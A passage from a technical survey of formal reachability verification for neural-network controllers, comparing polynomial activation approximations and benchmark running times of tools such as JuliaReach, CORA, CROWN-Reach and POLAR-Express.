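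Order reduction is therefore needed again, and it now involves choosing among monomials as well as generators. Trapiello and colleagues, who call their version a symbolic polynotope, enclose the terms with the shortest generators using a few new variables. Xie and Alanwar limit both the total degree and the number of independent generators. In their image and pattern classifiers with layers of 200 neurons, each layer adds about 200 independent generators. Reducing the independent generators to 128 lowered the certified share of the input plane by at most 1.3 percentage points. A control loop, unlike these classifiers, repeats the reduction in every period.

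### Chebyshev instead of Taylor polynomials

Xie and Alanwar's main change is to the polynomial for each activation function. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. Around zero, this distance is π/2 for tanh, the limit mentioned in the previous section, and π for the sigmoid. A Chebyshev polynomial interpolates the function at points spread across the whole interval and has no such limit. The wider the interval, the higher the degree it needs. Xie and Alanwar give these largest errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4]:

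| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

The rest of the verifier receives only a polynomial and an error radius. It substitutes the polynomial zonotope into the polynomial and adds the radius to the remainder, so replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials requires no other changes. The network and a numerical integration step for the plant form one function, in which state and input share variables.

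The gains in closed loops are much smaller than the table suggests. At the published initial sets for TORA and cruise control, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions agree to eight digits. To find a difference, Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial set. On TORA with a sigmoid controller, the degree-4 Taylor version completed the analysis for sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version for sets up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times. For cruise control, the advantage was 5 percent. The Chebyshev version has no advantage for polynomial plants, which need no approximation, or for ReLU networks.

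Xie and Alanwar trace the remaining limit to their set representation, which encloses errors in a new box at every step. A better activation polynomial doesn't remove this wrapping effect. When they tightened the Taylor bounds, the Chebyshev version's advantage in their closed-loop tests fell from 33–38 percent to 9–22 percent. Splitting the set can make up such differences. On one plant, the Taylor version needed two boxes for a set close to the largest that the Chebyshev version could handle whole.

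Xie and Alanwar's guarantee covers the discrete function, not the differential equation behind it. They argue that the integration error is far smaller than the approximation errors they measure, but they don't add it to their sets. To extend the guarantee to the differential equation, a verifier would have to bound this error in each step and the states between steps.

### Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

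All the methods above build the input's expression layer by layer, whereas Sherlock, a verifier for ReLU networks, can treat the network as a single function. According to Trapiello and colleagues, it evaluates the network at sample points, fits a polynomial to the results and then solves an optimization problem to find an error bound that holds for every state, including those between the samples. As Goubault and Putot report, Sherlock passes the plant to Flow*, which can work with the input as a polynomial in the state plus an interval.

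Fitting one polynomial to the whole network avoids the build-up of error between layers. For ReLU(ReLU(x)) on [−1, 1], the line 0.5x + 0.25 differs from the true output by at most 0.25, and an exact optimizer finds that value however many ReLUs follow. In the two-neuron network, the polynomial x₂ + x₁x₂ has a maximum error of exactly 0.25, the same as the neuron-by-neuron quadratic enclosures. Fitting is therefore more useful for deep networks than for shallow ones.

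The optimization takes the most computation. It's a mixed-integer program, in which a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable neuron records whether the neuron is active. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of combinations to check. The fit also becomes harder with more network inputs, because the polynomial has more coefficients and the samples have to cover more dimensions. ReachNN avoids the mixed-integer program by using Bernstein polynomials and bounding the error from the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. According to Trapiello and colleagues, this still takes a lot of computation and scales poorly with the number of inputs.

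Both methods handle one output at a time, so the airplane's six-output controller needs six fits and six error bounds in every control period. The separate error intervals also lose relations between the outputs. Suppose a network sends the same signal, |x|, to two motors, with x in [−1, 1]. The best linear fit for each output is 0.5 ± 0.5, so the computed difference between the motors can be anything from −1 to 1. With |x| written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), DeepZ gives 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ for both outputs. The error is just as large, but both outputs contain the same ε₁ and ε₂, so their computed difference is exactly zero.

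## Benchmark results: precision and running time

Running times on complete closed loops show whether Algorithm 1's short control periods compensate for the lost link between input and state. The paper that introduced the method, presented at AAAI 2022, reported the first such measurements.

### JuliaReach against Sherlock in 2022

Schilling and colleagues compared JuliaReach with Sherlock, which fits one polynomial to a whole ReLU network. They ran both tools on a laptop with a four-core 2.2 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, and averaged five runs for each of six problems from the 2021 competition:

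| Problem | Control inputs | Control periods | JuliaReach | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 2 | 50 | 93 s | 526 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 1 | 20 | 2,040 s | 30 s |
| Cruise control | 1 | 50 | 1 s | 4 s |
| Single pendulum | 1 | 20 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4 s | stopped after 6 s |
| Airplane | 6 | 20 | 29 s | stopped after 169 s |

On the unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach split the initial set into 24 boxes and analysed them one after another, using Taylor models of order 10 and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵. Sherlock did not need to split the set, but it had to repeat its network analysis for each of the controller's two outputs. On TORA, whose controller has only one output, Sherlock was 68 times faster because JuliaReach had to split the initial set into many boxes.

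The last four rows compare running times and computed sets but not proofs. Sherlock accepts only networks that also apply ReLU at the output, so Schilling and colleagues changed the controllers of these four problems. With an output ReLU, negative values become zero and a pendulum's controller can push in only one direction. The changed controllers no longer meet the original requirements. The two tools computed about equally tight sets for cruise control, but JuliaReach computed tighter ones for the single pendulum.

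On the double pendulum, Sherlock diverged after the first control period. Splitting each of the four state variables into 30,000 pieces only delayed the divergence until after the seventh period. A full grid that fine would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ boxes, so Sherlock presumably ran on a single box. Each side of such a box is only 0.00001 wide, so the size of the initial set can hardly explain the divergence. Schilling and colleagues say that Sherlock's analysis is approximate for controllers with several outputs. On the airplane, Sherlock diverged after ten periods, although Schilling and colleagues had already shrunk the initial set because the changed controller made the trajectories spread quickly.

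JuliaReach's developers ran these experiments and probably knew their own tool's settings better than Sherlock's. Sherlock still did much better on TORA. JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in the 2021 competition.

### The 2026 competition

The most recent comparison is from the 2026 competition. Each team packaged its tool in a Docker image, and all the tools ran on one server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory. The table shows Sasaki and colleagues' results for three of the four tools. Times are in seconds and are for completed proofs unless otherwise noted. Where a tool split the initial set, the number of boxes is in brackets.

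| Problem | Control periods | JuliaReach | CORA | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 20 | 66 (240) | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 10 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 10 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 7.1 (21) | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Single pendulum | 20 | 4.1 (12) | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | 825 (72) | unknown, 5.6 | 67 (225) |
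| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 20 | violation, 0.4 | violation, 5.6 | violation, 1.2 |
| Airplane | 20 | violation, 1.9 | violation, 6.8 | violation, 6.1 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 30 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | no proof | 412 (recursive splitting) | 135 (640) |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 22 (25) |
| Quadrotor | 50 | unknown, 9.5 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) |
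| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown, 7.5 | unknown, 95 | no result |
| CartPole | 500 | no result | 227, smaller initial set | unknown, 6.5 |

JuliaReach's times for the quadrotor and docking problems seem to come from smaller initial sets, on which its proofs succeeded. CROWN-Reach's results include an instance named "Balancing", which is probably the CartPole problem, in which a cart has to balance a pole.

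JuliaReach is the fastest of the three tools on cruise control, the unicycle, and TORA with the sigmoid and tanh controllers. On those two TORA benchmarks it is between 20 and 51 times faster than the others. It doesn't split the initial set for them, and the conversion back to a Taylor model is exact because the controller has a single output. The cruise-control plant is almost linear, with only a small nonlinear term for air drag. These conditions probably explain the short times, although the competition report doesn't give the time for each part of the analysis.

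All three tools find the violations quickly, since a single trajectory is enough to prove a violation. JuliaReach and CORA enclose that trajectory with a set-based analysis, while CROWN-Reach uses an ordinary simulation for the double pendulum. A numerical error in such a simulation could in principle look like a violation, but here the results of all three tools agree.

### Targets narrower than the initial set

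Sasaki and colleagues don't explain why JuliaReach proves some problems and not others. One possible reason is the room that each requirement leaves for the computed set to grow. The table compares the width of the initial set with the width of the range that the states must reach, for one variable of each problem:

| Problem and variable | Initial width | Required width | Ratio | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
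| Unicycle, vertical coordinate | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 | proof |
| TORA, smaller controllers, cart position | 0.02 | 0.3 | 15 | proof |
| Single pendulum, angle | 0.175 | 1 | 5.7 | proof |
| Navigation, horizontal position | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | proof for one controller |
| Quadrotor, altitude | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.15 | no proof |
| Quadrotor, altitude, smaller initial set | 0.008 | 0.12 | 15 | proof |
| CartPole, cart position | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 | no result |

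Every problem that JuliaReach proves allows the computed set to grow to several times its initial width. The full quadrotor problem requires the altitude range to shrink to 15 percent of its initial width. Without the link between the plant's state and the controller's output, the computed set can contract only through the plant's own damping, and the quadrotor's vertical motion has none. CORA and CROWN-Reach keep this link, and both prove the full problem.

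The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Making the initial set 100 times narrower also reduces every other error, including the quadratic terms that JuliaReach puts into the remainder with orderQ = 1 and the errors of the network analysis. Separating these causes would require running JuliaReach with and without the link on the same problem.

Splitting the original set into smaller boxes can't easily solve the quadrotor benchmark. The set that JuliaReach can handle is 100 times narrower in six variables, so covering the original set would take 10¹² boxes of that size. Larger boxes might work, but Sasaki and colleagues report only this size.

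CROWN-Reach uses 1,024 boxes, cutting the three position variables into eight parts each and one speed into two. Like the unicycle's position x, the position variables affect the motion only through the network, so cutting them mainly tightens the linear bounds on the network. This shows that the error in those bounds dominates CROWN-Reach's analysis. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can represent part of the network's curvature, which may be why CORA takes only 33 seconds and reports no split. Its network analysis can also refine the activation enclosures automatically.

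### Frequent sampling in CartPole

The CartPole controller updates its input every 0.02 seconds, and the pole must be almost still between 8 and 10 seconds, so a verifier has to pass through the network 500 times. The cart's position and the pole's angle both start within 0.1 of zero and must come within 0.001 of it. This requires the computed range to shrink by an average of 1.1 percent per period over the first 400 periods. If a verifier overestimates the width by slightly more than that in each period, the computed range will not shrink.

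Sasaki and colleagues also suspect that the frequent control steps cause the difficulty. CORA proves the requirement in 227 seconds after reducing each initial radius to 40 percent. The earlier one-variable formulas suggest that CartPole would be especially hard for Algorithm 1, because an upright pole falls on its own and an unlinked set grows faster per second when the control period is shorter. JuliaReach has no CartPole result that could test this.

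### ReLU networks and the TORA problem

TORA shows JuliaReach's largest difference between two controllers for one plant. Sasaki and colleagues say that the approximation error for the ReLU controller is hard to control with JuliaReach's method. But the problems differ in more than the activation function:

| | ReLU controller | Smaller controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 neurons | 3 of 20 neurons |
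| Control periods | 20 of 1 second | 10 of 0.5 seconds |
| Initial widths | 0.1 in all four variables | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Boxes | 240 | 1 |

The initial set for the ReLU controller has about 400 times the volume of the other initial set. One of the two smaller controllers also seems to use ReLU in its hidden layers, since the results section calls it "ReLU/tanh", and JuliaReach proves that case in 0.12 seconds. Wang and colleagues, whose tool POLAR-Express competes with JuliaReach, tested four controllers with three layers of 20 neurons on the smaller TORA problem. JuliaReach proved all four, including one that uses only ReLU. ReLU alone is therefore not the obstacle, and the difficulty probably comes from the wide initial set, the larger network and the longer run together.

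The network analysis is a likely source of the error, because TORA's plant is almost linear and has a single input. The lost link between the state and the control input could also contribute, since nothing in the plant damps the rotating arm. CROWN-Reach needs 12 boxes and splits only the cart's position and speed, which enter the plant's equations linearly. It chooses its activation bounds more flexibly than JuliaReach and also keeps a linear link, so the TORA results can't show how much each difference contributes.

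### The cost of the plant analysis

JuliaReach takes 825 seconds on the double pendulum, more than on all its other entries combined, probably because of the pendulum's plant. The single pendulum is a good comparison because JuliaReach uses the same tolerance and polynomial orders for both, and both runs cover 20 control periods of 0.05 seconds. JuliaReach takes 0.34 seconds per box on the single pendulum and 11.5 seconds on the double pendulum, 33 times as long.

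The network can't account for this difference. In the 2022 experiments, both controllers had two hidden layers of 25 neurons. One zonotope pass through the double pendulum's network takes about 21,000 multiplications by weights, so all 72 boxes together need about 31 million, which takes well under a second. The double pendulum's equations, however, contain products of sines, cosines and squared speeds, divided by an expression in the angles, and the integrator has to compute Taylor models for all of these in every step.

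JuliaReach verifies this problem with 72 boxes and CROWN-Reach with 225, even though JuliaReach's algorithm, as printed, loses a link that CROWN-Reach keeps. Splitting can compensate for the lost link here because the horizon is only 20 periods and the requirement lets each variable range from −1.7 to 2, about 12 times its initial width. The box counts are only roughly comparable, because CROWN-Reach divides its set evenly and might also succeed with fewer boxes.

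CORA's "unknown" result on the double pendulum after 5.6 seconds may be due to its settings. CORA succeeded on the navigation problem by splitting recursively for almost seven minutes, but the report doesn't mention a similar attempt for the double pendulum.

### Controllers trained for verification

In the navigation problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal region. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and control the same plant from the same initial set. They differ only in that one was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states, which makes the second controller's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input.

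The difference between the standard and robust controllers affects the results more than the choice of tool does. CORA takes 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach needs 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach can't verify the standard controller, but verifies the robust one in 7.6 seconds.

A less sensitive network helps Algorithm 1 because its output range is smaller, so pairing a state with the wrong input matters less, and because fewer of its neurons may need an approximation. The results don't show which effect is larger. CORA's developers introduced this kind of training, so the benchmark also promotes their research. However, the robust controller helps all three tools.

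### The narrow margin in spacecraft docking

The docking requirement limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear rule, since the plant itself is linear. The initial set also leaves little margin. At the closest starting corner, where both coordinates are 70, the limit is 0.403, while the highest initial speed, with both components at 0.28, is 0.396. Widening the computed speed range by only 2 percent could make it cross the limit there.

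JuliaReach proves the requirement when the initial speed components are at most 0.14 instead of 0.28. The highest initial speed is then 0.198, about half the limit. CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, so the initial margin can't be its only problem.

Wang and colleagues tested an easier version of spacecraft docking, so their result doesn't contradict the other published one. Each coordinate starts between 24 and 26, both velocity components start at exactly −0.1378, and the network has two layers of 64 neurons instead of 256. The initial speed is 0.195, and the limit is at least 0.27. JuliaReach verified this version in 37 seconds, while POLAR-Express took 46 seconds on 12 threads.

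### Faster libraries and unchanged verdicts

The competition used the same 12 problems and the same hardware in 2025 and 2026, so the two years are directly comparable. JuliaReach became much faster on four problems:

| Problem | 2025 | 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s | 3.5 times |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 40 min | 14 min | 2.9 times |
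| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s | 2.8 times |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s | 2.3 times |

Sasaki and colleagues attribute this speedup in the plant analysis to a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries. Changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, so part of the gain may only restore earlier speed. The set of verified, falsified and unknown results stayed essentially the same for all tools, so the rewrite apparently brought no new proofs.

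The change since 2022 is harder to interpret. The unicycle's running time fell from 93 to 7 seconds and TORA's from 2,040 to 66, but the later runs used a server instead of a laptop. JuliaReach's later unicycle run also used a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 10⁻¹⁵, a lower order in time (3) and 21 boxes instead of 24, and it evaluated the final set at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last time interval. These changes in settings may explain as much of the speed-up as better software or hardware.

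### JuliaReach in the POLAR-Express experiments

Wang and colleagues published their comparison in April 2023. They ran seven tools on a laptop-class six-core processor at 2.2 GHz and searched for good settings for each one. Benchmarks 1 to 5 are small plants with two or three state variables, and Benchmark 6 is the smaller TORA problem. Each of the six has four controllers with different activation functions. The POLAR-Express times are for a single thread, and all times are in seconds:

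| Problem | JuliaReach | CORA | POLAR-Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 4 of 4 decided, 17–20 | 4 of 4, 3–7 | 4 of 4, 0.2–2.7 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0 of 4, 19 | 3 of 4, 1–4 | 4 of 4, 0.03–3.2 |
| Benchmark 3 | 4 of 4, 18 | 4 of 4, 2–5 | 4 of 4, 1.2–7.9 |
| Benchmark 4 | 4 of 4, 17 | 4 of 4, 1–3 | 4 of 4, 0.05–0.2 |
| Benchmark 5 | 0 of 4, 19 | 3 of 4, 1–3 | 4 of 4, 1.8–3.8 |
| Benchmark 6 | 4 of 4, 20 | 4 of 4, 3–9 | 4 of 4, 0.1–0.8 |
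| Cruise control, tanh | unknown, 30 | proof, 4 | proof, 5 |
| Attitude control | proof, 20 | proof, 2 | proof, 11 |
| Quadrotor | unknown, 61 | unknown, 2,219 | proof, 1,007 |

JuliaReach's times are similar on almost all of the small problems, although the networks and plants differ a lot. Wang and colleagues traced most of this time to memory allocation. They also timed the first run, while JuliaReach by default reports a second run after a warm-up. Julia compiles code during the first run, which probably adds several seconds to each of their times.

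The smaller TORA problem shows how much this choice can matter. Wang and colleagues report about 20 seconds for JuliaReach, while the 2026 competition reports 0.12 and 0.15 seconds for the same initial set, target and network size. The software was also rewritten and the processor was faster, but neither change is likely to explain a factor of more than 100.

The verification results are more informative than the running times. JuliaReach fails on Benchmarks 2 and 5 with all four activation functions, so the choice of activation function isn't the cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to large approximation errors. In Benchmark 2, the initial set is 0.2 wide in both variables, twice as wide as in Benchmarks 1 and 3. In Benchmark 5, the initial set is only 0.02 wide and the target is at least eight times as wide, but the network has three layers of 100 neurons instead of two layers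 of 20. Benchmark 5 and the standard navigation controller both show that a large target isn't enough for a proof.

Benchmark 3 provides contrary evidence. Its target for the first variable is exactly as wide as the initial range, yet JuliaReach still gets a conclusive result for all four controllers after up to 60 periods. The plant may provide enough damping, or the software may preserve more of the link than the printed algorithm does.

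The experiment also included a simple combination of the network verifier α,β-CROWN and the plant tool Flow*, which passes only ranges from the network analysis to the plant. It verified none of the four controllers in Benchmark 6 and ran for 110 to 260 seconds on each. CROWN-Reach uses related network bounds and the same plant tool but keeps the link between the network's inputs and outputs. In 2026 it verified the corresponding TORA problems in 6 and 7 seconds. This is some of the best available evidence that keeping the link helps, but the two tests used different machines and settings, and CROWN-Reach's developers chose its settings in 2026.

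Wang and colleagues had an interest in a good result for POLAR-Express and may have missed better settings for competing tools. For example, they don't report any splitting for JuliaReach, although its developers use splitting on several problems. They also found that CORA's computed sets for the quadrotor didn't contain all simulated trajectories, although an overapproximation must contain them all. The 2026 report shows CORA's quadrotor sets together with simulations and doesn't mention such a problem.

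Some more recent comparisons by tool developers leave out JuliaReach. In 2026, Shen and Chou compared their tool, DiffReach, with immrax on 128 random initial sets of a quadrotor, using an RTX 4090 graphics card. The two were about equally fast, but immrax's sets were much larger, and up to 95 percent of them became infinite. Shen and Chou describe immrax's method as interval propagation. In the 2026 competition, immrax used a newer method based on polytopes for five of its six results, so this comparison provides little evidence about those five.

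### What the running times leave out

The competition's running times cover only the final run, not the time spent finding settings that succeed. JuliaReach's developers chose a tolerance for each problem, from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and picked the number of boxes for each variable. CORA's developers also tuned their parameters for every problem. An engineer with a new system would first have to repeat this search.

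The running times also depend on how many processor cores each tool uses. JuliaReach analysed TORA's 240 boxes one after another, at about 0.27 seconds each. If they were spread perfectly over the server's 64 cores, they would take about one second, less than the 2.9 seconds of CROWN-Reach, which already uses several threads. Real programs rarely reach that speed-up, particularly if they spend much of their time allocating memory. Still, the speed ranking on this problem depends partly on whether each tool runs in parallel, which has nothing to do with precision.

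CORA runs in MATLAB, JuliaReach in Julia and immrax in JAX, while CROWN-Reach combines a network library with Flow*. Sasaki and colleagues warn readers to allow for these differences and say that the competition isn't meant to rank the tools. The developers of all four tools co-authored the report.

Some results are for modified versions of the benchmark problems. JuliaReach verifies the quadrotor and docking problems, and CORA verifies CartPole, only for smaller initial sets than the originals. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the pilot can choose among several accelerations, but each tool fixes one strategy in advance. JuliaReach always uses the middle acceleration and proves safety for initial climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5. CORA and CROWN-Reach use the worst acceleration and find a violation at −22.5.

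The fourth tool, immrax, takes 0.12 seconds for cruise control and 0.04 seconds for each of the smaller TORA controllers. Both times are shorter than JuliaReach's, but they aren't directly comparable because immrax assumes continuous feedback. The report's table marks immrax's attitude-control result as falsified, but the text describes it as verified.

The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Other tools might do better on larger networks, because the network analysis would take a greater share of the running time.

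No tool in the 2026 field carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer, so JuliaReach can only be compared with such a tool across years. The smaller TORA problem allows a rough comparison. With ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output, POLAR-Express took 0.1 seconds on one thread of the 2023 laptop-class processor, and JuliaReach took 0.12 seconds on the 2026 server. With a sigmoid controller, the times were about 0.75 and 0.15 seconds. POLAR-Express's layer-by-layer method therefore took at most a few times longer than the zonotope pass on this problem. On the quadrotor, it took 1,007 seconds but produced a proof, which JuliaReach could not.
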